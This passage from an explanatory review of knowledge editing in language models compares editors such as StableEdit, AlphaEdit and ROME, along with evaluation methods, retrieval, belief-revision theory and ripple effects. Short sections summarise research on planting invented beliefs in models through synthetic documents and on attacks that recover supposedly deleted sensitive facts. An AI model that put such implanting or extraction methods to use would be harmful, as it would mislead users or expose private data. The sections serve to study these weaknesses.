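Here $\hat\mu$ is the running mean and $\hat\Sigma$ is a running estimate of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Whitening shrinks directions in which gradients vary a lot and enlarges those in which they vary little. The overlap between the updates from two edits, $a$ and $b$, is then

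$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle = \gamma^2\,(\tilde g_a\cdot\tilde g_b)(\phi_a\cdot\phi_b)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\phi$ is a list of numbers that depends on the inputs. If the whitened gradients are at right angles, the overlap is zero even when the inputs are similar. Ma and colleagues prove that, for unrelated edits, the expected overlap approaches zero as the running estimates improve. They also prove that the expected squared size of each update stays below a fixed limit.

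On this account, stability is self-reinforcing because moderate updates change the gradients slowly, which keeps the running averages accurate and the next updates well centred. This would explain why the later half of a sequence of edits worked better when the model had already gone through the earlier half. StableEdit therefore begins with a warm-up, usually of 2,000 edits, to collect statistics before the edits that matter. That may be too few for full whitening, because the gradients have about 4,096 entries and the covariance formula needs more samples than entries. Ma and colleagues suggest that poor early estimates may be why StableEdit sometimes performs worse than UltraEdit at first and better later.

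The proofs assume that each edit is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. They also assume that gradients change smoothly with the weights, that their variance in every direction stays between fixed limits, and that the drift in their mean and covariance shrinks faster than one over the number of steps. Edits based on news aren't independent, because related facts often change together. An election can replace a whole cabinet in a week, and the gradients for those edits would probably share a direction that the running mean, built from thousands of other edits, would be slow to remove. The result about right angles doesn't cover such edits.

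Fading drift is the hardest assumption to check. Limiting the size of each update doesn't make the updates shrink, so fading drift doesn't follow from the theory's own conclusions. Ma and colleagues found that their running estimates changed less and less, but a running average does this anyway, because each new batch counts for a smaller share of the total.

Updates at right angles can still interfere. Suppose one edit changes the value for Norvane, and a later edit changes another firm's value in a direction at right angles to the first change. If the firms' keys have an overlap of 0.8, the later edit also moves Norvane's value, by 0.8 times as much as it moves the other firm's. This doesn't directly undo the switch to Reyes, but it can affect Norvane's founder and head office, which are stored in the same value. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty facts, the updates were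 nearly at right angles from the start, and the model still forgot.

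## Whether edits hold

An editing formula can ensure that one layer returns the intended value for one key, but the model may still not answer "Tomas Reyes" when someone asks who runs Norvane. Published success rates for the same editors range from almost 100% to almost zero, and much of the difference comes from how researchers ask the question and grade the answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They used questions that the model had got wrong, taught it one right answer at a time, and started each edit from the original weights. Under the scoring that most editing papers had used, the methods succeeded 96.8% of the time on average. The average was 38.5% when the same methods were tested on the same model and questions, but the edited model had to answer as it would for a user.

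### How a test can supply part of the answer

The older scoring relies on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer during testing. Yang and colleagues use the example "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?", to which the correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad".

| Words the test has supplied | Model's next word | Correct next word | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beyoncé | BC | wrong |
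| BC | Jean | Jean | right |
| BC Jean | is | and | wrong |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | right |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | right |

The model gets three words out of five and scores 60%. Without this help, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores nothing.

A failed edit about Norvane could get half marks in the same way. If the model starts its answer with "Ada", the test marks that word wrong and replaces it with "Tomas", which makes "Reyes" much easier to guess.

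The older tests help the model in four ways. Besides teacher forcing, they use the edit's exact wording in the question, give credit for partly correct answers, and cut the answer off at the length of the right one. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these aids using 3,000 questions and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The table shows scores as percentages, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

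| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four aids | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

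GRACE, which works almost like a lookup table, loses most of its score when other text precedes the question. For the other four methods, letting the model decide when to stop causes the largest drop. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes to the test are made. For example, letting the model decide when to stop lowered ROME's score by 48 points without the instructions, instead of 23.

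Edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked about April Fools' Day, correctly began "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The repeated name still tells a user what they wanted to know, but the April Fools' Day answer is wrong. Part of the fall to 38.5% therefore reflects models failing to finish an answer properly, which is a real fault but a different one from failing to store the fact.

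### A thousand edits in a row

News arrives continuously, so an editor also has to work on a model it has already changed many times. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, then tested all of them without the four aids. Average reliability was 12.4% on Llama 2, 8.9% on Mistral and 6.5% on Llama 3. Fine-tuning retained the most edits, 23% to 53% depending on the model, but on Llama 3 its locality score fell to 0.4%. GRACE had perfect locality but a reliability of about 2%.

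In a smaller test, researchers used MEMIT to write 100 facts in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. Later edits damaged earlier ones, and later batches scored lower even when first tested. MEMIT did better with larger batches, and best with all 1,000 facts at once, but neither it nor fine-tuning reached 30% at any batch size.

AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues did not test, lasts longer. Ren and colleagues let the model write an answer and had a larger language model judge whether that answer meant the same as the correct one. The table shows reliability, as a percentage, for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

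| Edits so far | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| 10 | 73 | 74 | 83 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 83 |
| 200 | 0 | 73 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Whole benchmark | 0 | 0 | 69 |

MEMIT's score hardly changes for hundreds of edits and then drops to zero, so a test that stopped at 200 edits would have made it look stable.

AlphaEdit's result depends heavily on its settings. With a weak penalty on the size of each change, single edits to Llama 3 succeeded 87% of the time, but only 37% of edits succeeded after a full sequence. With a penalty ten times as strong, single edits succeeded 65% of the time, and 67% of edits succeeded after a full sequence. A researcher who tuned the method on single edits would therefore choose the setting that does worse over a full sequence. On Llama 2 and Mistral, AlphaEdit scored close to zero after a full sequence with either penalty.

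### Why two papers from 2026 seem to disagree

Two papers at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 give very different impressions of the field. Ren and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After sequential edits, AlphaEdit averaged 24.16 out of 100 across reliability, generalisation, locality and portability. SCR, a retrieval method that stores the new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt, averaged 60.19.

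Ma and colleagues report that their own editor, StableEdit, had a reliability of 72.4% and a generalisation score of 66.9% after 500,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. It scored 60.4% for generalisation on questions rewritten in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a detective.

The two papers differ in almost every part of the test.

| | Ren and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama, Mistral, Qwen and a reasoning model, 7 to 14 billion weights | Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-J, 6 to 8 billion weights |
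| Strongest editor of original weights | AlphaEdit | StableEdit |
| Longest sequence | More than 1,000 edits, one at a time | 2 million edits, 100 at a time |
| Marking | A language model judges a freely written answer | Token matching against the right answer |
| Test of general ability | Mathematics, science and general knowledge, after up to 100 edits | Five sentence-classification tasks, after up to 30,000 edits |

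Much of the gap comes from how the papers mark answers, as the scores of unedited models show. Both papers use ZsRE, a set of questions whose new answers are mostly false, so an unedited model has little chance of giving them. Ren and colleagues report a reliability of 2.7% for the unedited Llama 3.1, while Ma and colleagues report 36.8% for the unedited Llama 3. The models and versions of the test differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a difference of 34 points. Ma and colleagues seem to have given credit for answers that matched only in part.

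The score of 72.4% needs to be compared with the model's score before editing. On the benchmark with 500,000 edits, the unedited Llama 3 scored 24.9% on the edited questions and 35.5% on their rewordings. The 24.9% figure may be an error, because the other three models scored slightly lower on the rewordings than on the original questions. StableEdit raised the score on rewordings from 35.5% to 66.9%, about half of the possible improvement.

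A model can also raise its token-matching score by learning the usual form of the answers. On another benchmark, Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits to Llama 3. Its score rose by 62 points on the edited questions, but also by 42 points on supposedly unrelated ones. If the edits had changed only the chosen facts, the second score would have stayed the same. The model probably learned what kind of answer is correct on the benchmark, which would have raised its score on the edited questions too.

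The rise also shows that the "locality" score doesn't measure locality as defined. In both papers, the main locality score compares the model's answers to unrelated questions with reference answers, not with its answers before editing. Ren and colleagues' unedited reasoning model therefore scores only 15.5 on locality. A perfect editor that left these answers unchanged would average about 79 over the four tests, so SCR's 60.19 is closer to the maximum than it looks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a score above the unedited model's counts as better locality, even though it means unrelated answers have changed.

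The two papers agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find that MEMIT and MEND collapse over long sequences of edits in most settings, that AlphaEdit fails on Mistral, and that AlphaEdit's results on Llama 3 depend on the benchmark. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, AlphaEdit's reliability after 20,000 edits was 86% on ZsRE but only 6% on FEVER, which asks whether claims are true. Both papers also find that a model can keep some general abilities after many edits. The reasoning model averaged 53.5% on mathematics before editing and 53.1% after 100 edits with AlphaEdit, although ROME reduced the same score to zero. StableEdit kept scores on the sentence-classification tasks close to their original level for 30,000 edits.

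Normalising gradients, as UltraEdit and StableEdit do, therefore seems a real advance in keeping a model usable. It is unknown how many of the 500,000 facts the model would state correctly in its own words. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that token matching may not fully capture the real effects of editing. They point to *The Model Agreed, but Didn't Learn* (2026), a paper on "surface compliance", in which a model gives the desired output without having learned the fact. Applying Ren and colleagues' test to StableEdit would help settle the question, because their judge agreed with human markers on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

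Both papers use models that are small by current standards, since researchers need access to the weights and enough computing power to run thousands of edits. Interference may be lower in larger models, but within the range tested, the weaker methods still failed on the larger models. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, ROME's reliability fell from 68% for single edits to 0.1% after a full sequence of edits.

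### What happens when the model keeps thinking

An edit can produce the intended word at the start of an answer and still fail a few sentences later. Ren and colleagues edited the reasoning model to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax, which doesn't exist. The model's output began with "Hornax", then described this as the Latin name for Hercules, and concluded with the true answer, Hercules. In another case, the edit made the Persian king Darius III the spouse of Atreus, a king in Greek myth. The output began with Darius, then described the two as a mismatch, and concluded that Atreus had no verified spouse.

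Ren and colleagues say that reasoning often brings back outdated knowledge, but they give examples and no rate. Their examples may also make the problem look worse than it is for ordinary news. A model that questions a marriage between Atreus and Darius is using its other knowledge sensibly. Reyes's appointment contradicts only the old fact about Lind, so the model would have less reason to reject it. But while reasoning, it might still recall several years of articles about Lind and return to her name.

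Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that leading editing methods fail even on simple negations, which suggests that an edit can tie a subject to an answer largely regardless of what the question means. This is unsurprising for ROME, because words after "Norvane" don't affect its key. "The chief executive of Norvane is not" therefore gets the same push towards "Tomas Reyes" as the sentence without "not", and later layers would have to undo it.

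Ordinary tests of generalisation don't detect this because they only reword the question, which leaves the expected answer unchanged. A model that output "Reyes" whenever the prompt contained "Norvane" would pass them.

### Directions that the model hardly uses

Ren and colleagues also offer a general explanation of why edits do so much damage. A layer represents each input as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Across inputs, these points vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves them even slightly in a direction where they hardly vary, the shift can be large compared with their normal variation.

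To measure this, they collect the representations of $n$ inputs, subtract the average, and find the main directions of variation. Direction $k$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the typical size of a representation in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit moves a representation by $c_k$ in the same direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In one layer of Llama 3.1, with $n$ = 100,000, the largest singular value was 194 and the smallest was 0.0000034. A shift of 0.001 would be about 0.2% of the typical size in the direction with the largest singular value, but about 94,000 times the typical size in the direction with the smallest.

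The argument rests on three stated assumptions. The first is that representations vary much more in some directions than in others, which the measurements support. The second is that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to work. The third is that the main directions stay roughly the same over a short series of edits, although Ren and colleagues found that the little-used directions move quickly.

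If every edit also pushes in the same direction, the disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits. This is the worst case, because unrelated pushes would partly cancel. StableEdit is designed to remove the push that edits share, so its results don't contradict the theory.

The theory's weak point is the step from a large relative change to a wrong answer. A shift can be many times larger than a near-zero starting value and still be too small to have much effect on later layers. Ren and colleagues accept that a large $R_k$ doesn't by itself imply failure, and call their account a hypothesis that others could disprove.

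Their measurements give some reason for doubt. After one AlphaEdit edit to the reasoning model, $R_k$ was above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in most of the layers they measured, yet 100 such edits hardly changed the model's mathematics scores. The average $R_k$ after one edit was also almost the same for AlphaEdit and ROME in most of these layers, although AlphaEdit preserved the model over 100 edits and ROME ruined it. The measure therefore doesn't show early on which method will fail.

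Over longer sequences, a larger $R_k$ was associated with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. For AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret. As edits accumulate, $R_k$ rises and reliability falls, so the two would correlate whether or not one causes the other.

### Retrieval and further training as alternatives

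Retrieval did best in almost all of Ren and colleagues' comparisons, including those on events, where an editor had to break each event into several triples. Some of the same researchers had designed the retrieval method, SCR, and the test suited it because its store held only the new facts and was far smaller than one like Wikidata. Even so, SCR's reliability on Llama 3.1 fell from 97% with 10 facts to 85% with 1,000. It also took about twice as long to answer as a model edited with AlphaEdit.

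The text that retrieval adds to a prompt also affects answers to unrelated questions. Ren and colleagues separately compared answers to such questions, token by token, with those of the unedited model. After the full sequence of updates, 46% were identical with SCR, 1.3% with AlphaEdit and 100% with GRACE. Many of the changed answers may still have had the same meaning.

A developer can't rely on retrieval to repair a badly edited model. When Ren and colleagues added SCR's retrieval to a model that ROME had edited 100 times, the model still scored zero on every test. The right fact was available, but the edits had destroyed the model's ability to use it. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, adding retrieval brought reliability to 85%, the same as retrieval with the unedited model, though the edited model reasoned less well with the new facts.

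WikiBigEdit, the benchmark behind the figure of 500,000 edits, tests methods on real changes to Wikidata. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built it from successive versions of Wikidata, with more than 500,000 questions in eight time steps. They found that the editing methods of the time handled updates on this scale poorly. Retrieval worked best, though it answered more slowly, and ordinary further training also did better than specialised editing. StableEdit came later and does much better than those editors, but Ma and colleagues compare it only with other methods that change the weights. They argue that retrieval scales poorly because its store and the work needed to answer each question keep growing, which is a reason to measure both against the accuracy gained.

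Further training can also make a new fact hold more firmly than tests of editing methods would suggest. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on many generated documents that all treated an invented claim as true. They checked whether a model used the claim in related problems, kept to it when challenged or told to examine it, and represented it internally like things learned in ordinary training. Targeted edits to the weights did poorly on these tests, while training on documents often passed them, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

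This shows that a fact added after pre-training need not remain superficial. It fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a model could use a fact better after training on varied texts than on a repeated sentence. Reyes's appointment should be a favourable case, because it is plausible and has many natural consequences for documents to mention. The method also needs a collection of documents for each fact, and success with one implanted fact doesn't show that a model could absorb thousands in a row without losing earlier ones.

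### Removing a fact from the weights

Deletion needs a stricter test than replacement. If Lind wants her home address removed, nobody should be able to get it out of the model, whether they ask "Where does Ada Lind live?" or try other means.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used editing methods including ROME to delete facts from GPT-J and then tried to recover them. One kind of attack only reworded the question and sampled many answers. Another read the model's internal representations layer by layer, since an answer may be visible in a middle layer even if later layers suppress it. An attack counted as successful if the deleted answer appeared in a short list of candidates. This standard is sensible for an address, because someone with a short list can check each entry.

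The attacks recovered the supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that other layers may still hold a fact after one layer is edited. The Tau Herculis case is a milder version of the same problem. The model returned to the old answer after reasoning for long enough, without anyone trying to extract it.

Patil and colleagues also tested defences against the attacks, such as removing the answer from the middle layers as well as the final output. Their defences stopped some attacks, but none stopped them all. A firm that edits Lind's address out of a model therefore can't show that the address is gone by asking the model where she lives.

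## What else must change when one fact changes

When Reyes replaces Lind, other things that a model or a store holds about the two of them may become wrong.

| Item | After the succession | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Home town of Norvane's chief executive | Changes to Reyes's | Who holds the post |
| Lind's employer | May change | Whether Lind left the firm or took another role there |
| A plan to meet Lind about a contract | May need changing | Whether the meeting needs Lind or the chief executive |
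| Norvane's founder | Still Lind | Nothing about the succession bears on it |

Writing the new fact to a graph or a model doesn't settle all of these. A graph leaves every other record unchanged, which is right for the founder but may be wrong for the employer. Training or editing a model does change other answers, but how much each one changes depends on how its key overlaps with the new fact's key. The keys can overlap even when the other fact doesn't follow from the new one.

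### Why logic doesn't say what to give up

Logicians call this problem belief revision. The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and goes by their initials, AGM. It represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that already contains everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out three operations:

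- Expansion, $K + p$, adds the sentence $p$ and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes enough that $p$ no longer follows.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. It first removes the opposite of $p$, then adds $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Contraction is the difficult step. Suppose someone believes that Lind is chief executive, and that if Lind is chief executive, she signs Norvane's contracts. They then learn that she doesn't sign them. They could drop the rule, or keep it and conclude that Lind isn't chief executive. Either way they give up one belief and end up consistent, so there is no logical reason to prefer one choice to the other.

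AGM therefore needs something from outside logic. A "selection function" chooses the best of the largest sets of old beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted sentence. If it chooses several, only the beliefs they share are kept, which in this case would mean dropping both. One way to choose is to rank beliefs by how much they explain, so that general rules usually outrank single facts. Under that ranking, AGM would drop the belief that Lind is chief executive, which would be wrong if she were on leave.

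The AGM rules don't guarantee locality either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they permit an operation that responds to any contradiction by discarding everything except the new sentence and its consequences. Learning that Lind doesn't run Norvane could then remove the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed an additional rule to prevent this. Under this rule, if a set of beliefs splits into parts about separate subjects, new information may change only the part it concerns.

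### Correcting a belief and recording a change

The same sentence can have different consequences depending on whether it corrects a belief or records a change in the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon call the first a revision and the second an update. Suppose someone knows that either Lind or Reyes, but not both, sits on Norvane's board, and then learns that Lind is not on it. If this is a revision, the board hasn't changed, so Reyes must be on it. If it is an update, Lind may have left the board, so Reyes may or may not be on it.

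Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, gives the two rules in terms of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be:

$$[K * p] = \min([p], \preceq_K), \qquad [K \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min([p], \preceq_w)$$

Here $[K]$ is the set of worlds that fit the old beliefs, $[p]$ is the set in which the new sentence is true, and $\diamond$ stands for update. Revision picks the worlds in $[p]$ that are closest to the old beliefs as a whole. Update takes each world $w$ in $[K]$ separately and finds the worlds in $[p]$ closest to $w$.

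The old beliefs allow two worlds, one with only Lind on the board and one with only Reyes. The new fact is that Lind isn't on the board. Revision keeps only the world that fits this fact, so Reyes must be on the board. Update changes the world with only Lind into one with neither and leaves the world with only Reyes alone, so Reyes may or may not be on the board.

Revision gives the right answer if a register shows that Lind never had the seat. Update gives the right answer if a court has barred Lind from the board, whether or not she was on it. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, either a book or a magazine is on a table, and a robot is told to put the book on the floor. Revision would conclude that the magazine is now on the table, even though it may have been on the floor all along.

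Neither rule handles a resignation. If Lind has just resigned from the board, she must have been on it, so Reyes wasn't and still isn't. Update doesn't give this result because it never rules out any of the old worlds. Lang argues in *Belief Update Revisited* (2007) that update suits only an action that makes a sentence true and returns no observations. Revision can handle a changing world as long as each fact is labeled with a time.

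Revision gives the right answer in all three cases if each statement specifies a time. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ mean that Lind and Reyes, respectively, were on the board before the news, and let $L_2$ and $R_2$ mean that they are on it afterwards. Exactly one of $L_1$ and $R_1$ is true. Reyes's position hasn't changed, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are either both true or both false.

| News | In symbols | Is Reyes on the board now? |
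|---|---|---|
| Lind never had the seat | not $L_1$ | Yes, because $R_1$ must be true |
| A court bars Lind, whatever her position was | not $L_2$ | Unknown, because $L_1$ could be either |
| Lind resigns | $L_1$, then not $L_2$ | No, because $R_1$ must be false |

A program therefore needs the valid times in a graph to tell which conclusions to draw from "Lind is not on the board", as well as to answer questions about the past. Later news can also settle an earlier question. In an example from Lang, Alice heads a computer science lab and Bob a mathematics lab on Monday. One of them resigns on Tuesday, and on Wednesday we learn that Charles now runs the mathematics lab. We can then conclude that Bob resigned and Alice still heads her lab.

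### Deriving consequences or recording what supports them

The simplest way to keep a consequence up to date in a graph is to derive it at query time instead of storing it. To find the home town of Norvane's chief executive, a query looks up who holds the post and then where that person comes from. Once Reyes's record replaces Lind's, the same query returns Reyes's home town, if the graph contains it.

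This approach has limits, for example when updating Lind's employer. One store might hold (Ada Lind, employer, Norvane) as a separate record, while another derives it from a rule that chief executives work for their firms. Both return the same answer until Lind is replaced as chief executive. After that, the first store still returns Norvane and the second returns nothing. The first store's answer is correct only if Lind stayed at Norvane, perhaps as chair.

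The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Abe and Bob, who both expect the Liberal Party to back a steel subsidy and a Liberal MP, Ms Smith, to vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When they learn the party won't, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob now expects her not to. A test of their beliefs before they learned this would have found no difference between them.

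Some consequences can't be derived again, or aren't worth deriving again. For example, an assistant that planned a meeting with Lind did so at a particular time for particular reasons. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle developed in 1979, records such reasons. When a premise fails, the system withdraws the conclusions that relied on it, directly or indirectly, unless they have other support. A 1986 version by Johan de Kleer labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so it could keep one set of conclusions for the case where Lind left Norvane and another for the case where she became chair.

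Recording what supports each belief also helps when a belief is restored. Under Recovery, a disputed AGM rule, removing a belief and then restoring it brings back everything lost with it. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she had a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although only the novel supported them. A system that had recorded the novel as their source would not restore them.

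### PACMI, a recent test of cascading withdrawal

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the notes that an AI agent keeps in ordinary language. Their system links notes that support or use one another and gives each note one of four labels. An agent's notes on Norvane might change like this:

| Note | Link | Label after the news about Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Lind is chief executive of Norvane | none | Superseded |
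| Lind can approve the contract | The note about Lind's job supports it | Needs verification |
| Meet Lind on 12 March to sign | It uses the note about approval | Historical only |
| Lind founded Norvane | none | Active |

When news arrives, a language model compares it with each note and classifies how the two relate. The news may repeat, refine, update or contradict the note, apply to a different time without conflicting with it, or be unrelated. If the news updates a note, the system marks that note as superseded. It then follows the links from that note and labels the notes that depend on it, without deleting any text. A note about a similar subject, such as the one about the founder, keeps its label because no link leads to it.

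The labels affect which notes the system retrieves. For a question about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to the score of an active note and 0.04 to one that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from a historical note and 0.22 from a superseded one. A separate "premise checker" looks for questions based on an old fact, such as "What should I ask Norvane's chief executive, Ada Lind?", and adds both the old and the current fact to the prompt.

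Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 cases, each with six notes, one piece of news and three questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Questions about the present | Questions with an outdated premise | Questions about the past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
| A language model rewrites the notes | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
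| Linked notes without labels (A-MEM style) | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

Rewriting notes in place did the most harm, because it destroyed the old values that questions about the past required.

PACMI's lead comes mostly from the premise checker. Removing it raised errors on the 100 questions with an outdated premise from 3 to 50. Removing the cascade raised errors over all 300 questions only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Wang and colleagues suggest that the test was too small to show a benefit. Five of a case's notes fit in the prompt, and the news was nearly always among them, so the answering model could often infer the consequences itself.

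The test also gave PACMI the links between notes. Working out from ordinary text that a meeting depends on someone's job is hard, and if a link were missing, PACMI would not update the plan. Every case had the same chain of three notes, and every linked note was supposed to change, so the test could not show whether PACMI withdraws too much. Withdrawing too much seems a real risk. In the Norvane example, PACMI only flags Lind's authority for checking, yet it already treats the meeting that depends on it as no longer current. If Lind has kept her authority as chair, PACMI will have withdrawn a valid plan.

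### How far an edit spreads through the weights

The consequences of an edit must come from how the model uses what it has stored, because its weights contain no list of links that a program could follow. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how often those consequences follow. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after it. Their benchmark covers 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 invented changes, 1,000 of them to facts about popular subjects, and tests facts within two links of the edit.

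They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. A low score therefore means that the edit didn't spread properly, or spread where it shouldn't have. The table shows four of their six tests as questions about Norvane, with the average accuracy (%) of two editors on GPT-2 XL.

| What the test checks | Example | Right answer | ROME | MEND |
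|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which firm does Tomas Reyes run? | Norvane | 27 | 39 |
| A further fact about the new object | What is the home town of Norvane's chief executive? | Reyes's home town | 38 | 17 |
| A question that reaches the subject indirectly | Who runs the firm that Lind founded? | Reyes | 38 | 14 |
| Other facts about the same subject | Who founded Norvane? | Lind | 38 | 34 |

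The result in the last row is the most worrying. After a successful ROME edit, the model kept only 38% of its correct answers about the subject's other relations, all of which should have stayed the same. This fits how ROME works, since it replaces a value that holds many facts about Norvane at once. One of the two remaining tests checks that the edit carries over to another name for the subject, and editors scored at least 87% on it in every setting. The other checks that adding one value, such as a Madrid office, doesn't remove others, such as the Oslo one.

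ROME's score for logical consequences on GPT-J was 53.8% when the edited subject was chosen at random but 5.5% when it was well known, perhaps because more facts depend on well-known subjects. In 200 cases where a ROME edit to LLaMA failed to carry over to a related fact, the model kept its old answer only 20.5% of the time. It gave a non-answer such as "unknown" 45% of the time, and a wrong or irrelevant answer in the remaining cases.

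Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. A prompt beginning "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA, averaged over the three groups of facts. But even with such prompts, GPT-3 got only a third of the logical consequences of recent facts right, and it often declined to answer questions about them. So a model that retrieves the record about Reyes may still fail to work out what follows from it, although current models reason much better than GPT-3 did.

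MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, focuses on questions that need several steps, like the one about the chief executive's home town. An edit teaches the model to output "Tomas Reyes" after a question about Norvane. To answer the home town question, the model has to arrive at Reyes internally and then recall where he is from, which the edit never trained it to do. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the name first and then recall the town, but the low portability scores in Ren and colleagues' tests suggest that this doesn't solve the problem.

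Models fail on reversed questions for a different reason. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, which researchers call the "reversal curse". ROME's design makes this failure likely because it changes what the model recalls when it reads "Norvane", and the question "Which firm does Tomas Reyes run?" doesn't contain that word. A knowledge graph stores the link once, and a query can follow it in either direction.

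Later work has investigated why edits spread unevenly. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares GradSim, a measure of how similar two facts' gradients are, with how well an edit to one fact spreads to the other. Gradient similarity also governs interference, so an edit changes unrelated facts with similar gradients but hardly changes logical consequences with dissimilar ones. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for the unwanted changes, which it attributes to correlations in the model's internal representations.

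Another approach includes the consequences in the edit. ChainEdit, cited in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), uses logical rules to pass an edit along a chain of related facts. Rules can handle the reversed question about Reyes, but someone still has to decide whether any rule connects Lind's old job to her current employer.

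### When nobody can say what should follow

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the right outcome of an edit is often undefined. One reason is that a single sentence can fit many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and there is no agreed method for choosing between these. The same problem arises in ordinary cases. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we couldn't tell from that fact alone where they lived instead.

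The consequences of a changed fact also depend on background beliefs. Two reasonable people can disagree about whether Lind still works at Norvane because one thinks founders usually stay on as chair and the other thinks they usually leave. To judge an edited model's answer about her employer, a tester would need to know what the model assumed about founders before the edit.

Most editing methods also receive only a prompt and a new answer, with no source or date, so changing "Lind" to "Reyes" doesn't show whether the edit is an update or a revision. Hase and colleagues also question whether a model has one set of beliefs to revise, since it learned from many authors and may express different authors' views in different contexts. If a model is more like a database than a reasoner, its developers are responsible for keeping its contents consistent.

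Their objection applies to some of Cohen and colleagues' examples. Cohen and colleagues say that moving Rome from Italy to France should change both the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in Rome. The first change follows because the Colosseum is in Rome, but the second doesn't, because Romans would still speak Italian if the border had moved last week.

Hase and colleagues offer a partial answer to their own argument, which is to build a small world in which the right outcome is known. They trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of simple sentences based on Wikidata, in which some facts make others more likely. Where someone studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. A separate statistical model calculates what a rational reader should believe after each edit:

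$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{u} p(\text{occupation} \mid u)\; p(u)$$

The sum covers every university $u$ the person might have attended. Suppose 20% of one university's graduates are lawyers and 60% are engineers, while at a second university 70% are lawyers and 20% are engineers. If an edit makes it 95% likely that someone went to the second university and 5% that they went to the first, the probability that they are a lawyer should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 67.5%, and "lawyer" should replace "engineer" as the best guess.

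The edited model always gave the new university. When the edit should also have changed a second answer, such as the occupation, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. It also failed to connect a sentence with the statement that the sentence is true.

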